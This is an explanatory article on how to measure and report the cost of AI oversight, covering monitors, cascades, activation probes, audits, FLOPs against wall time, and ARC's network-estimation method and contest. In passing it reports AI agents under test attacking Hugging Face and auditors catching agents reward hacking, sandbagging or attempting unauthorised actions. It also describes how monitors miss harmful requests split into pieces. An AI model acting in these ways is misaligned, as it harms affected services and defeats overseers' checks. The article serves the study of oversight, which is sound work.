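# Measuring the cost of AI oversight and choosing baselines for claims that it is cheap

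## What oversight costs and what a claim of cheapness says

Oversight of an AI system is any process that checks what the system does or produces. It uses computation, time, money and human labour. Researchers who propose a new oversight method often make a cheapness claim, which is a claim that the method costs less than some alternative. Cost matters because it affects which safeguards companies adopt. The older name for the cost of making a system safe is "alignment tax", and the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a company could lose many customers by being even 10% more expensive than its competitors.

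Claims that oversight is cheap are hard to compare. If one team counts only computer time and another adds the wages of the people who read the alerts, they can report costs thirty times apart for the same method.

### Monitoring, auditing and verification

Monitoring means checking a system while it runs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, monitors conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a check that uses very little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. Together, the two stages add about 1% more computation. An arrangement like this, in which a check that uses more computation runs only on what the first check flags, is called a cascade. Its escalation rate is the share of items that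 reach the second check.

An audit examines a set of records, or the system itself, at a chosen time and usually in more depth. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported its audit of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The investigators used API credits (prepaid access to AI models) worth roughly $400,000 at OpenAI's prices, which OpenAI supplied free, so METR paid nothing for the computation.

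Verification checks a specific product against a definite standard, such as whether a proof is valid. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean lets mathematicians trust AI-generated proofs. Much of the work is in writing the mathematics in Lean. Participants at one workshop worked eight hours a day for five days to complete the remaining goals of a proof.

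### Tokens, activations and error rates

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. A forward pass is one run of the model's calculations from input to output. The model can take in a whole prompt in one pass but needs another pass for each token it writes, which is why long answers are slow. Each pass also produces activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, which the model normally uses and then discards. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input.

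These distinctions correspond to very large differences in running time. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compared ways of catching AI agents that were about to take unauthorised actions. A separate language model that reasoned in writing before giving its verdict took 33 seconds per call on one data-centre chip. An extra forward pass to score the action took 32 to 97 thousandths of a second. Reading a probe took 9 to 19 millionths of a second on an ordinary processor.

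A fast monitor is of little use if it misses harmful items, so every cost figure should be reported with the monitor's detection rate and false positive rate. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Most monitors give each item a score and flag those that score above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

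Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had several AI models audit transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (agents cheating on a test) and around 80% of the sandbagging (agents hiding what they can do). Trying to catch the remaining cases produced more false alarms.

A 5% false positive rate means 50,000 false alarms per million harmless items. Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare the harm is. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in deployment, so most of what a monitor flags is harmless. They set a maximum false positive rate and measure how much harm each monitor catches within it. They avoid the F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, because it changes with the proportion of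 harmful items, which is much higher in a benchmark than in real traffic.

### The parts of the cost

Five things make up the bill: computation for each item, human review of the flagged items, harmless work that the monitor blocks, delay, and the fixed cost of building and testing the monitor. One identity holds them together:

> cost per item = fixed cost ÷ number of items + monitor cost + flag rate × review cost + cost of wrongly blocked work and delay

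The operator incurs a fixed cost only once, and it is easy to overlook because the cost per item doesn't include it. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking its classifiers to find weaknesses, and the 1% doesn't include any of that time. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers. The commercially hosted systems cost between $0.34 and $2.41 per paper to run, but the paper notes that these figures understate the cost of the benchmark because they exclude planting the errors and judging every review.

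The monitor cost, for a monitor that is itself a language model, is mostly a matter of tokens. Pramod and colleagues write it as a sum of two products:

> monitor cost = tokens read × price per token read + samples × tokens written × price per token written

"Samples" is the number of times the monitor scores the same item so that the operator can average the results. Pramod and colleagues used five for their locally run monitors. The number of tokens read depends heavily on the monitor's design. In a conversation of 100 messages with 100 tokens each, a monitor that looks at each message alone reads 10,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 505,000, because the total grows with the square of the number of messages. Pramod and colleagues note that this is a worst case and that real conversations require less reading, partly because many monitors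 run only after the agent's own messages. The extra reading may still be worthwhile, because a monitor that sees only single messages can miss a harmful request that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces.

The cost of human review is the number of cases reviewed multiplied by the cost of reviewing each one, and either factor can dominate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI checks on US food-aid payments, with staff looking into each AI flag. False flags took as long to check as true ones. The paper compared ordinary staff review alone with ordinary review combined with AI flags. Where both could reach the target, ordinary review alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combination if a flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much if it took 10 minutes, with the same AI in both cases.

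Oversight burdens users when it blocks harmless work. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use, or 500 per million. Any price put on a refused chemistry question would be a guess, which is probably why refusals are usually reported as a rate and left out of the cost.

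Delay is separate from computation, though both are measured in seconds. In *The Agent Knew*, the 33-second monitor call used only 3.2 seconds of chip time when the chip was handling 24 calls together. Electricity and hardware costs depend on the 3.2 seconds, but an agent that must wait for the verdict waits far longer. The fastest agent in the study needed 5.8 seconds for its own turn. Letting the agent continue while the monitor works removes the wait, but some harm is then caught too late, since stolen data, as Pramod and colleagues note, cannot be recalled.

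Human review also adds delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies report how long their staff take to review and fix a problem after a monitor correctly flags it, because a surge of flags can overwhelm reviewers and make even an accurate monitor ineffective.

### A hypothetical service

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. A service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day at $0.01 each, so it costs $10,000 a day to run. Its operator adds a monitor that adds 1% to the computing cost, or $100 a day. The monitor flags 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 a day. Reviewers earn $60 an hour and spend 6 minutes on each flag, so reviewing a day's flags takes 50 hours and costs $3,000.

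| Daily cost | Amount | Share of running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Service without oversight | $10,000 | 100% |
| Monitor computation | $100 | 1% |
| Human review of 500 flags | $3,000 | 30% |
| Oversight in total | $3,100 | 31% |

Overhead is the cost that oversight adds, as a share of the cost of running the system without it. The "1% overhead" rises to 31% when the cost of human review is included. Making the monitor's computation free would reduce that to 30%, while halving the number of flags would reduce it to 16%. The review bill overtakes the computing bill at only 17 flags a day.

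Most of the review money is spent on harmless exchanges. Suppose 100 of the day's million exchanges are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 410 flags are false alarms, which account for $2,460 of the $3,000 spent on review. The false positive rate is 0.041%, more than a hundred times lower than the 5% at which Hall and Thompson reported their results. At 5%, review would cost about $300,000 a day, thirty times what the service costs to run. An auditor with that error rate can't send every flag to a person, but it can still estimate how common a problem is from a sample, which is the use Hall and Thompson recommend.

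The table leaves two terms of the identity at zero. If the monitor cost $365,000 to build and test and stays in use for a year, that adds $1,000 a day. If the service holds each flagged exchange until a reviewer clears it, and each harmless one held costs a dollar in lost business, that adds another $410 a day. With both included, overhead is 45%. Delays also depend on staffing. Seven reviewers on eight-hour shifts can clear 560 flags a day, so a day with 1,000 flags leaves 440 waiting overnight.

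A flag rate of 0.05% looks high compared with one real system. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) in five months and sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to human reviewers, many of them set off by OpenAI's own tests. That is at most one alert per 10,000 trajectories. At that rate, the hypothetical service would have 100 flags a day and an overhead of 7%, still seven times the advertised figure. A coding trajectory is much longer than a chat exchange, so six minutes would rarely be enough to review one.

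OpenAI's more recent *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) suggests how a company keeps the number down. It describes a cascade of several automated stages, from activation probes through a model that reviews the traffic to investigative agents, followed by the human response.

### The five parts of a complete claim

A reader cannot check the claim "our monitor is cheap because it adds only 1%" or compare it with another, because it leaves out most of what determines the 1% figure. A complete claim that oversight is cheap includes the unit, the costs counted, the baseline, the level of protection and the workload.

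Reports may give the cost of oversight in dollars, hours, tokens or seconds, and converting between these units requires assumptions about wages and prices that readers may not share. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which is about measuring the time AI saves, advises reporting the cost of running the model in money, in a separate column from the reviewers' time.

Even when the unit is settled, a figure may cover less than readers assume. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) presents software for attaching monitors to AI agents and reports that a first monitor adds about 0.4 milliseconds to a very simple agent's run. The monitors in that test return immediately without checking anything, and the paper states plainly that it measured the framework's overhead and not the work of real monitors. Someone who quoted the figure without that caveat would leave out the time that checking takes. A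 monitor like the one in *The Agent Knew*, which takes 33 seconds per call, would take about 80,000 times as long.

The baseline is the alternative against which a method's cost is compared. In the hypothetical service, the baseline is no monitor. Suppose the operator had instead been running an older monitor that raised the same 500 flags but used $10,000 of computation a day, as much as the service itself. Counting only computation, the new monitor is 100 times cheaper than the old one. With review included, it is about four times cheaper, at $3,100 a day instead of $13,000. The same monitor can therefore be accurately described as adding 1% or 31% to the cost of the service, or as 100 times or about four times cheaper, depending on the baseline and whether review is counted.

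A monitor's cost has to be reported with the level of protection it provides, given as a detection rate and a false positive rate at the threshold the operator actually uses, because a monitor that flags nothing has no review costs. The report should also state how many items the monitor handles, how long they are, and how many are harmful. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation may be inexpensive on three-message chats but prohibitively expensive on an agent's day-long run.

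With the parts filled in, the vague claim becomes something like this: "In dollars, counting computation and human review but not the cost of building the monitor, oversight adds 31% to the cost of running the service with no monitor. It catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.041% of harmless ones, on a million short exchanges a day of which about 100 are harmful." An operator with 10,000 similar exchanges a day can work out from this that the 31% would still apply, since the costs of computation and review both shrink with the traffic. The cost of building the monitor would not shrink. If this operator had to spend the same $365,000 over a year, that would be $1,000 a day, ten times the cost of running the service.

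## Operation counts, FLOPs and measured time

In the hypothetical service, the monitor's 1% overhead was calculated in dollars. Researchers who develop oversight methods more often report computation in technical units, and a method with low overhead in one unit can have high overhead in another.

| Measure | Definition | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic operation count | How the number of elementary steps grows with the size of the problem, leaving out constant factors | Predicting which method wins once the problem is large enough |
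| FLOP count | Number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications | Comparing the arithmetic in two methods, whatever the hardware |
| Token count | Number of tokens a language model reads and writes | Estimating the bill for a given model |
| Wall time | Elapsed time by the clock on stated hardware | Finding how long a job takes with today's code and machines |
| Latency | Time between submitting an item and getting its result | Finding how long a user or an agent must wait |
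| Throughput | Items processed per second | Working out how many machines the traffic needs |
| Price | Money a supplier charges for the computation | Budgeting |

FLOPs is the plural of FLOP (floating-point operation), whereas FLOPS usually means floating-point operations per second. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which some papers count as one operation and others as two.

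Token counts are comparable only within one model. A conventional language model performs roughly two FLOPs per token for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a monitor with 70 billion parameters does ten times as much arithmetic per token as one with 7 billion.

When a machine handles many items together, latency is no longer the inverse of throughput. A chip that takes two seconds to process a batch of 50 items has a throughput of 25 items per second, but each item still takes two seconds. This is why the slowest monitor in *The Agent Knew* took far longer to answer than the chip time it used.

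### Why the measures disagree

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed with image and language models that common measures of efficiency can contradict one another. A paper that calls a model efficient based on only one measure can therefore mislead readers.

One of their examples is a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. With patches 8 pixels wide, the model has 86.5 million parameters, performs 78.54 billion FLOPs per image and takes 7.17 milliseconds. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million parameters, performs 0.93 billion FLOPs and takes 0.11 milliseconds. The second version has 10% more parameters, which many papers use as a stand-in for computing requirements, but it needs 84 times fewer FLOPs and runs 65 times faster.

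FLOPs and time roughly agree in that example because the two versions share a design. When designs differ, the model with fewer FLOPs can take longer to run. Dehghani and colleagues cite a technique that splits a network's weight matrices into smaller factors. It can remove 75% of the FLOPs and still make the network slower on a GPU, because GPU software handles one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones.

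Asymptotic counts also mislead because they drop constant factors. A method that takes 1,000n steps beats one that takes n² steps only when n is above 1,000.

FLOP counts leave out memory traffic. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and on modern chips this fetching often limits speed. Running one input through a network layer with a million weights takes about two million FLOPs, or two for each weight fetched. Running 1,000 inputs together takes about 2,000 FLOPs for each weight fetched. A data-centre chip can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so with a single input its arithmetic units are mostly idle. A language model has to fetch its weights again for every token it writes, so a monitor that reasons in writing takes much longer than its FLOP count suggests, unless the operator runs many calls at once.

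Operations that depend on earlier results also have to run in order. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer vision transformer with a wider, shallower one that had similar numbers of parameters and FLOPs. The 48-layer model looked clearly better for the FLOPs it used, but it no longer looked clearly better when they measured time per image, because each layer has to wait for the one before it.

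Wall time captures all of this, but it also depends on the hardware, the software and the programmer's skill. A slow result may therefore come from the code rather than the method. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting a model's quality against every available measure of the resources it uses.

### Estimating a network's average output without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group that works on the theory of AI alignment, has published a method whose efficiency looks very different depending on whether it is measured in steps, FLOPs or seconds. ARC's long-term aim is to audit networks by working out from their weights how often they would do something dangerous, without waiting for the behaviour to appear in a test.

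Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) begin with a much simpler problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study multilayer perceptrons, in which each hidden layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n-by-n table of weights and then sets any negative results to zero, where n is the network's width. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over all inputs, given its weights.

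The usual approach is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs random inputs through the network and averages the outputs. The error of the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples. Each sample takes on the order of n² steps, because every layer has n² weights.

The new method starts from a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any input through the network. The description consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the n numbers, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants according to an exact rule.

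When negative numbers are set to zero, the resulting average generally has to be approximated, but the simplest case has a formula. If a number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/n^K, and each extra order takes about n times as many steps. A version that stores the higher-order cumulants in compressed form is faster again by a factor of n. For a fixed number of layers, the comparison is then:

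> sampling: time of order n² ÷ ε²
>
> new method: time of order n ÷ ε²

At width 256, the ratio between these is 256. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, and only as the width n grows with the depth held fixed, so it doesn't establish anything about a particular width. The requested squared error must be of order 1/n² or smaller, but it can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The proof also covers only polynomial activation functions (the step applied after each multiplication), whereas the main experiments use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and is not a polynomial. The new method's main weakness is depth, because its error grows with the number of layers and the error of sampling doesn't.

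The theorem leaves out large constants, as the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' FLOP formulas show. For third-order cumulants, the compressed version produces the same answer as the uncompressed one and, ignoring constants, should reduce FLOPs by a factor of n, the width. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the two largest terms of each formula give a reduction by a factor of about 5, not 256. The saving shrinks as layers are added and disappears by about 27 layers.

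### One experiment measured in FLOPs and in seconds

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks of width 256. With 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the FLOPs. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. With 8 hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

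These figures exclude redundant work that the program did. A table of cumulants contains many duplicates (the covariance of a with b is also the covariance of b with a), and Wu and colleagues subtracted the work of calculating them from the count instead of writing code to skip it. In wide networks, the adjusted count for multiplying by the weights is 7/18 of the full number of FLOPs for third-order cumulants and 5/32 for fourth-order ones.

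An appendix plots the same errors against wall time on recent data-centre GPUs (B200s). The method still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but it generally did worse than in the FLOP comparison. According to the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method is often slower than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for hardware. Most of the time is spent on a small fraction of the FLOPs, which run in slow, ordinary Python.

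Wu and colleagues expect better code to make the measured time match the FLOP count, since almost all the FLOPs are in matrix multiplications, which GPUs do efficiently. But in their appendix on FLOP counting, they attribute a large portion of the method's FLOPs to operations on individual entries, which weakens that argument. These operations do little arithmetic for each number fetched, so memory traffic could keep them slow even in well-written code. The hundredfold saving remains a forecast until someone writes that code.

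### Rare failures and trained networks

The FLOP result matters more for rare events, where the saving can be large enough to outweigh slow code. An event whose probability is far below 1/N will probably never occur in a sample of N inputs, so sampling gives almost no information about it. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their networks so that the average output became the probability of a rare event. Using about as many FLOPs as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30%. Plain sampling would need about 6 million inputs to do as well, roughly 1,100 times as much computation, so the new method could take hundreds of times longer per FLOP and still finish first.

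Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a more extreme example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, which is infeasible however efficient the code is. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could use about 3 million runs in total to estimate each probability separately, then multiply the three estimates.

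The same applies to training. If a dangerous event never occurs in the training samples, ordinary training can't teach the model to avoid it, but an estimate calculated from the weights could still include the event.

Nobody can yet do this for a trained network. The method assumes that the numbers inside the network nearly follow a bell curve, and tracks the largest departures that random weights produce. Training can make other departures important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The AI systems that people want to oversee are all trained, so the paper's savings don't yet apply to any real oversight task.

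### A contest with an exchange rate

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited others to improve on these results. ARC runs the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a computing budget. The entry's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it uses, or by a set minimum share if it uses less. Lower scores are better. Any method is allowed, including sampling.

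The organisers wanted to reward better algorithms and not better-tuned code, so they set the budget in FLOPs. Entries do their arithmetic through a software library that counts each operation. But a program also spends time on ordinary Python that the library can't see, and a contestant could hide arithmetic there. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives the original solution, which was to convert that time into FLOPs:

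> effective compute = counted FLOPs + 10¹¹ × seconds of other running time

The warm-up round used networks of width 256 and depth 8. A forward pass on one input takes 8 layers × 256² weights × 2 FLOPs, or 1,048,576 FLOPs. One millisecond of uncounted Python adds 0.001 × 10¹¹, or 100 million, FLOPs to the total, which equals about 95 forward passes. At that rate, 0.68 seconds would use up the round's whole budget of 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs.

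A fixed exchange rate lets the organisers rank every entry on one scale without disputes over whether slow Python should count. The rate is a choice, and a different one could reorder entries that mix the two kinds of work differently. At 10¹⁰ FLOPs per second, the same millisecond would count as about 10 forward passes, and at 10¹² it would count as about 950. AIcrowd calls its rate "unfavorable", meaning that work outside the counter is supposed to count for more than work inside it. That holds only if a program can't do more than 10¹¹ useful operations per second outside the counter. One modern processor core running well-tuned code can reach about that speed, and several cores can exceed it.

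The formula also makes scores depend on wall time, which the contest was designed to avoid. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries by a contestant who posts as jamesrahenry (2026), describes one team that tried a shortcut for multiplying matrices. The shortcut reduced the counted FLOPs but did worse overall because of the extra running time. According to a measurement in an earlier version of the census, the time taken by each call to the counting library counted as about 600,000 FLOPs, more than half a forward pass in the warm-up round. AIcrowd had assured entrants in its description of the contest that many small calls would do no harm.

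The number of FLOPs counted for an operation may not match the time it takes. The library counted the same number of FLOPs for 16-bit numbers as for 32-bit ones, although calculations with 16-bit numbers ran 16 times slower on the contest's software.

AIcrowd abandoned the exchange rate in the contest's second phase (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). Entries must now do all their computation through the counting library, and each may spend at most 0.4 seconds per network on other work such as loops and bookkeeping. The organisers enforce this with automated checks and human review, because it is harder to verify that an entry does no computation outside the library than to measure the time it spends there. ARC had also warned from the start that a program could cheat the counter by altering the totals in memory.

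### Stronger forms of sampling

ARC expected the best entries to avoid sampling entirely. For the first phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the depth at 32 layers instead of 8, and the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling. Depth probably explains much of this. One contestant measured a 46-fold advantage for ARC's third-order method over sampling with 4 layers, but only a 1.3-fold advantage with 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory at 16 layers, using 61.5 gigabytes, which a FLOP count would not show. For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Which method is more efficient therefore depends on the width and depth the organisers choose.

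The available first-phase results are public leaderboard scores. When AIcrowd announced the second phase, it was still re-running the entries on unseen networks. A final rescore had already removed two leading entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods are a stronger baseline than plain random sampling. Random points leave gaps and clusters, and these methods reduce the error by spreading the points more evenly. Wu and colleagues tested one such method at width 256 and found that it improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. A hundredfold advantage over plain sampling would therefore be a 10- to 100-fold advantage over that method, which is still substantial. The paper plots both baselines, but its headline figure uses plain sampling.

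ARC researchers had conjectured that some method that works from a network's structure could always beat random sampling, if only by a small margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. It disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false, although ARC still believes that such methods can always at least match random sampling. The note also points out that quasi-Monte Carlo often beats random sampling by the conjectured margin while still running inputs through the network. A method can therefore beat random sampling without using any knowledge of how the network works, which is another reason to use other baselines as well.

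The contest's plain baseline leaves much room for improvement. jamesrahenry reports one comparison in which random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of a fixed set of evenly spread directions, so plain sampling would need 2.36 times as many inputs to match it. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) combined a set of this kind with faster matrix multiplication and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's Monte Carlo reference. The number format also matters. The counter counts 64-bit arithmetic at twice the rate of 32-bit, so a baseline written in 64-bit numbers looks half as efficient as it would in 32-bit.

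A later entry by a team called Puffi scored about seven times better than the same reference. It used evenly spread inputs, skipped calculations that barely affected the result, and corrected its final estimate with cumulants calculated for about the first nine layers, where that approach is still accurate. The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

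## Marginal, shared and fixed cost

Probes save computation differently from ARC's estimator. They reuse a run of the network that the service needs anyway to produce its answer, so the cost of that run is shared. The marginal cost of oversight is the extra cost of overseeing one more item once the system is in place. For a probe, that is only a little arithmetic on numbers the model has already calculated. Building the probe is a fixed cost, which can be much larger.

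### How a probe works

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of activations, and the length of the list is the model's width. A linear probe, the simplest kind, has one weight for each number in the list:

> score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights, d is the width and b is a constant. To find the weights, developers run labelled harmful and harmless examples through the model, collect the activations, and adjust the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged, until the scores separate the two groups.

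The probe then has to combine the scores of many tokens into one. Averaging them is easy, but one harmful sentence in a long document barely changes the average. Other designs take the highest score from any short stretch of text.

Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so reading one layer costs 2d FLOPs per token and reading all L layers costs 2Ld. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They use 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

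> 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 FLOPs per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

Those dimensions are wrong for Gemma 3 27B. Google's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses the same values. The probe therefore needs 666,624 FLOPs per token, 77% more than the earlier count, and the separate classifier needs about 12,000 times as many as the probe. The conclusion still holds, because the probe adds only about 0.001% to the 54 billion FLOPs Gemma performs per token.

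The memory saving is of similar size. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) estimates that checking the activations of every layer in a 32-layer model needs about 768 kilobytes, while a separate classifier typically needs about 16 gigabytes.

The saving in time can be much smaller than the saving in arithmetic. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) uses a small classifier on a model's activations to detect useless repetition in its reasoning. On a model with 7 billion parameters, producing one token took 39 milliseconds and one call to the classifier took 5. The call was only eight times faster, although a linear probe on the activations of a model that size does about two million times less arithmetic than the model. The call also took 5 milliseconds on models of very different widths, which suggests that most of the time was spent starting the calculation. Calling the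 classifier after every token would add 13% to the running time, while calling it once per 32 tokens, the average in the paper's estimate, would add 0.4%. Better code can make each call faster, and the probes in *The Agent Knew* took only millionths of a second.

### When the saving disappears

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes with separate classifiers that read only the text. Their probe read one layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and pooled the token scores by taking the highest average over any 16 consecutive tokens. The probe's own arithmetic and this pooling, the only steps they counted, took 4.5 million FLOPs for an average interaction. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier with 4 billion parameters, took 3.4 trillion, about 760,000 times as many. This ratio is much larger than the one for Gemma, mainly because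 the probe reads one layer instead of 62.

The ratio applies only when the probe reads the activations of the model that is writing the text. Guan and colleagues also tested replay, in which they fed text from other models through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to obtain activations for the probe. Replay requires a full forward pass that nobody would otherwise have run. For 442 tokens, the average length in the original comparison, that comes to:

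> 2 × 32 billion × 442 ≈ 28 trillion FLOPs

The probe has gone from needing 760,000 times less arithmetic than Qwen3Guard to needing about eight times more. Some of the text came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and replaying that text takes about 21 times as much arithmetic as the small model needed to process it.

Replay can also make the probe less accurate. Guan and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe's AUROC was 0.971 on the 32-billion-parameter model's own text and 0.962 on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It fell to 0.887 on text from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, even though the probe's input also included that model's hidden reasoning. A text classifier trained on the same data reached 0.955 using only the visible prompt and answer.

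This matters for anyone without access to the activations. An outside auditor, or a company that builds its product on another developer's model, usually receives only text. It can pay to run a text classifier or to replay the text through an open model and read that model's activations, but the open model is not the system it wants to oversee. The developer could restore the saving by running the auditor's probe itself and sharing the scores, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer to run it properly.

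### What a cascade costs

The text classifiers in the same study were somewhat more accurate than the probes, which is a reason to use them even when activations are available. A cascade runs the more accurate monitor only on the items that seem to need it.

Suppose the first stage costs c₁ per item and the second costs c₂, and the escalation rate is f. For N items, the first stage costs N × c₁. It passes on f × N items, which cost f × N × c₂. Dividing the total by N gives:

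> cost per item = c₁ + f × c₂

The cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on everything if c₁ is less than (1 − f) × c₂.

Suppose the hypothetical service that handles a million exchanges a day for $10,000 would spend $2,500 a day to run a strong classifier on all of them. If a smaller classifier costs $200 a day and escalates 5% of the exchanges to the strong one, the cascade costs $200 + 0.05 × $2,500, or $325 a day. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that costs 10 cents a day and also escalates 5% lowers the total to about $125. But if the probe is less accurate and has to escalate 15% to catch as many harmful exchanges, the total is about $375, more than with the small classifier. When the first stage is almost free, the total cost depends almost entirely on the escalation rate.

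When the first stage is itself a language model, it can account for most of a cascade's cost. In one cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested, the first stage cost about a third as much per input as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the total. Even if it had escalated nothing, the cascade would have cost about a third as much as running the second stage on all traffic.

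A cascade misses any harmful item that its first stage discards. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful items and the second flags 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The operator can lower the first stage's threshold to pass on more harmful items, but this also raises f.

The later stages of a cascade can also be probes. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends a linear probe with terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups. The probe stops after the linear part for clear cases and goes on to the more complex terms for ambiguous ones. On a benchmark of harmful prompts, this performed about as well as calculating every term for every prompt and used only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. Every term uses the same activations, so the cascade needs no second language model.

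### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured how well monitors that share computation with a model can detect prompts asking for help with biological weapons. They wanted a cheaper alternative to using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that human testers had used to get harmful answers from a model.

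For comparison, they trained separate classifiers that cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the monitored model. They tested three kinds of linear probe:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt.
- The exponential moving average (EMA) probe keeps a running average of the token scores, in which the newest token counts for half, and reports its highest value.
- The suffix probe adds a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information and reads the activations at the end of it, so the model has to process some extra tokens.

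They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which reuses the computation of all the earlier layers. They judged each monitor by its detection rate at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

| Method | Assumed cost, as a share of the monitored model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| EMA probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
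| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About level with the 25% classifier |

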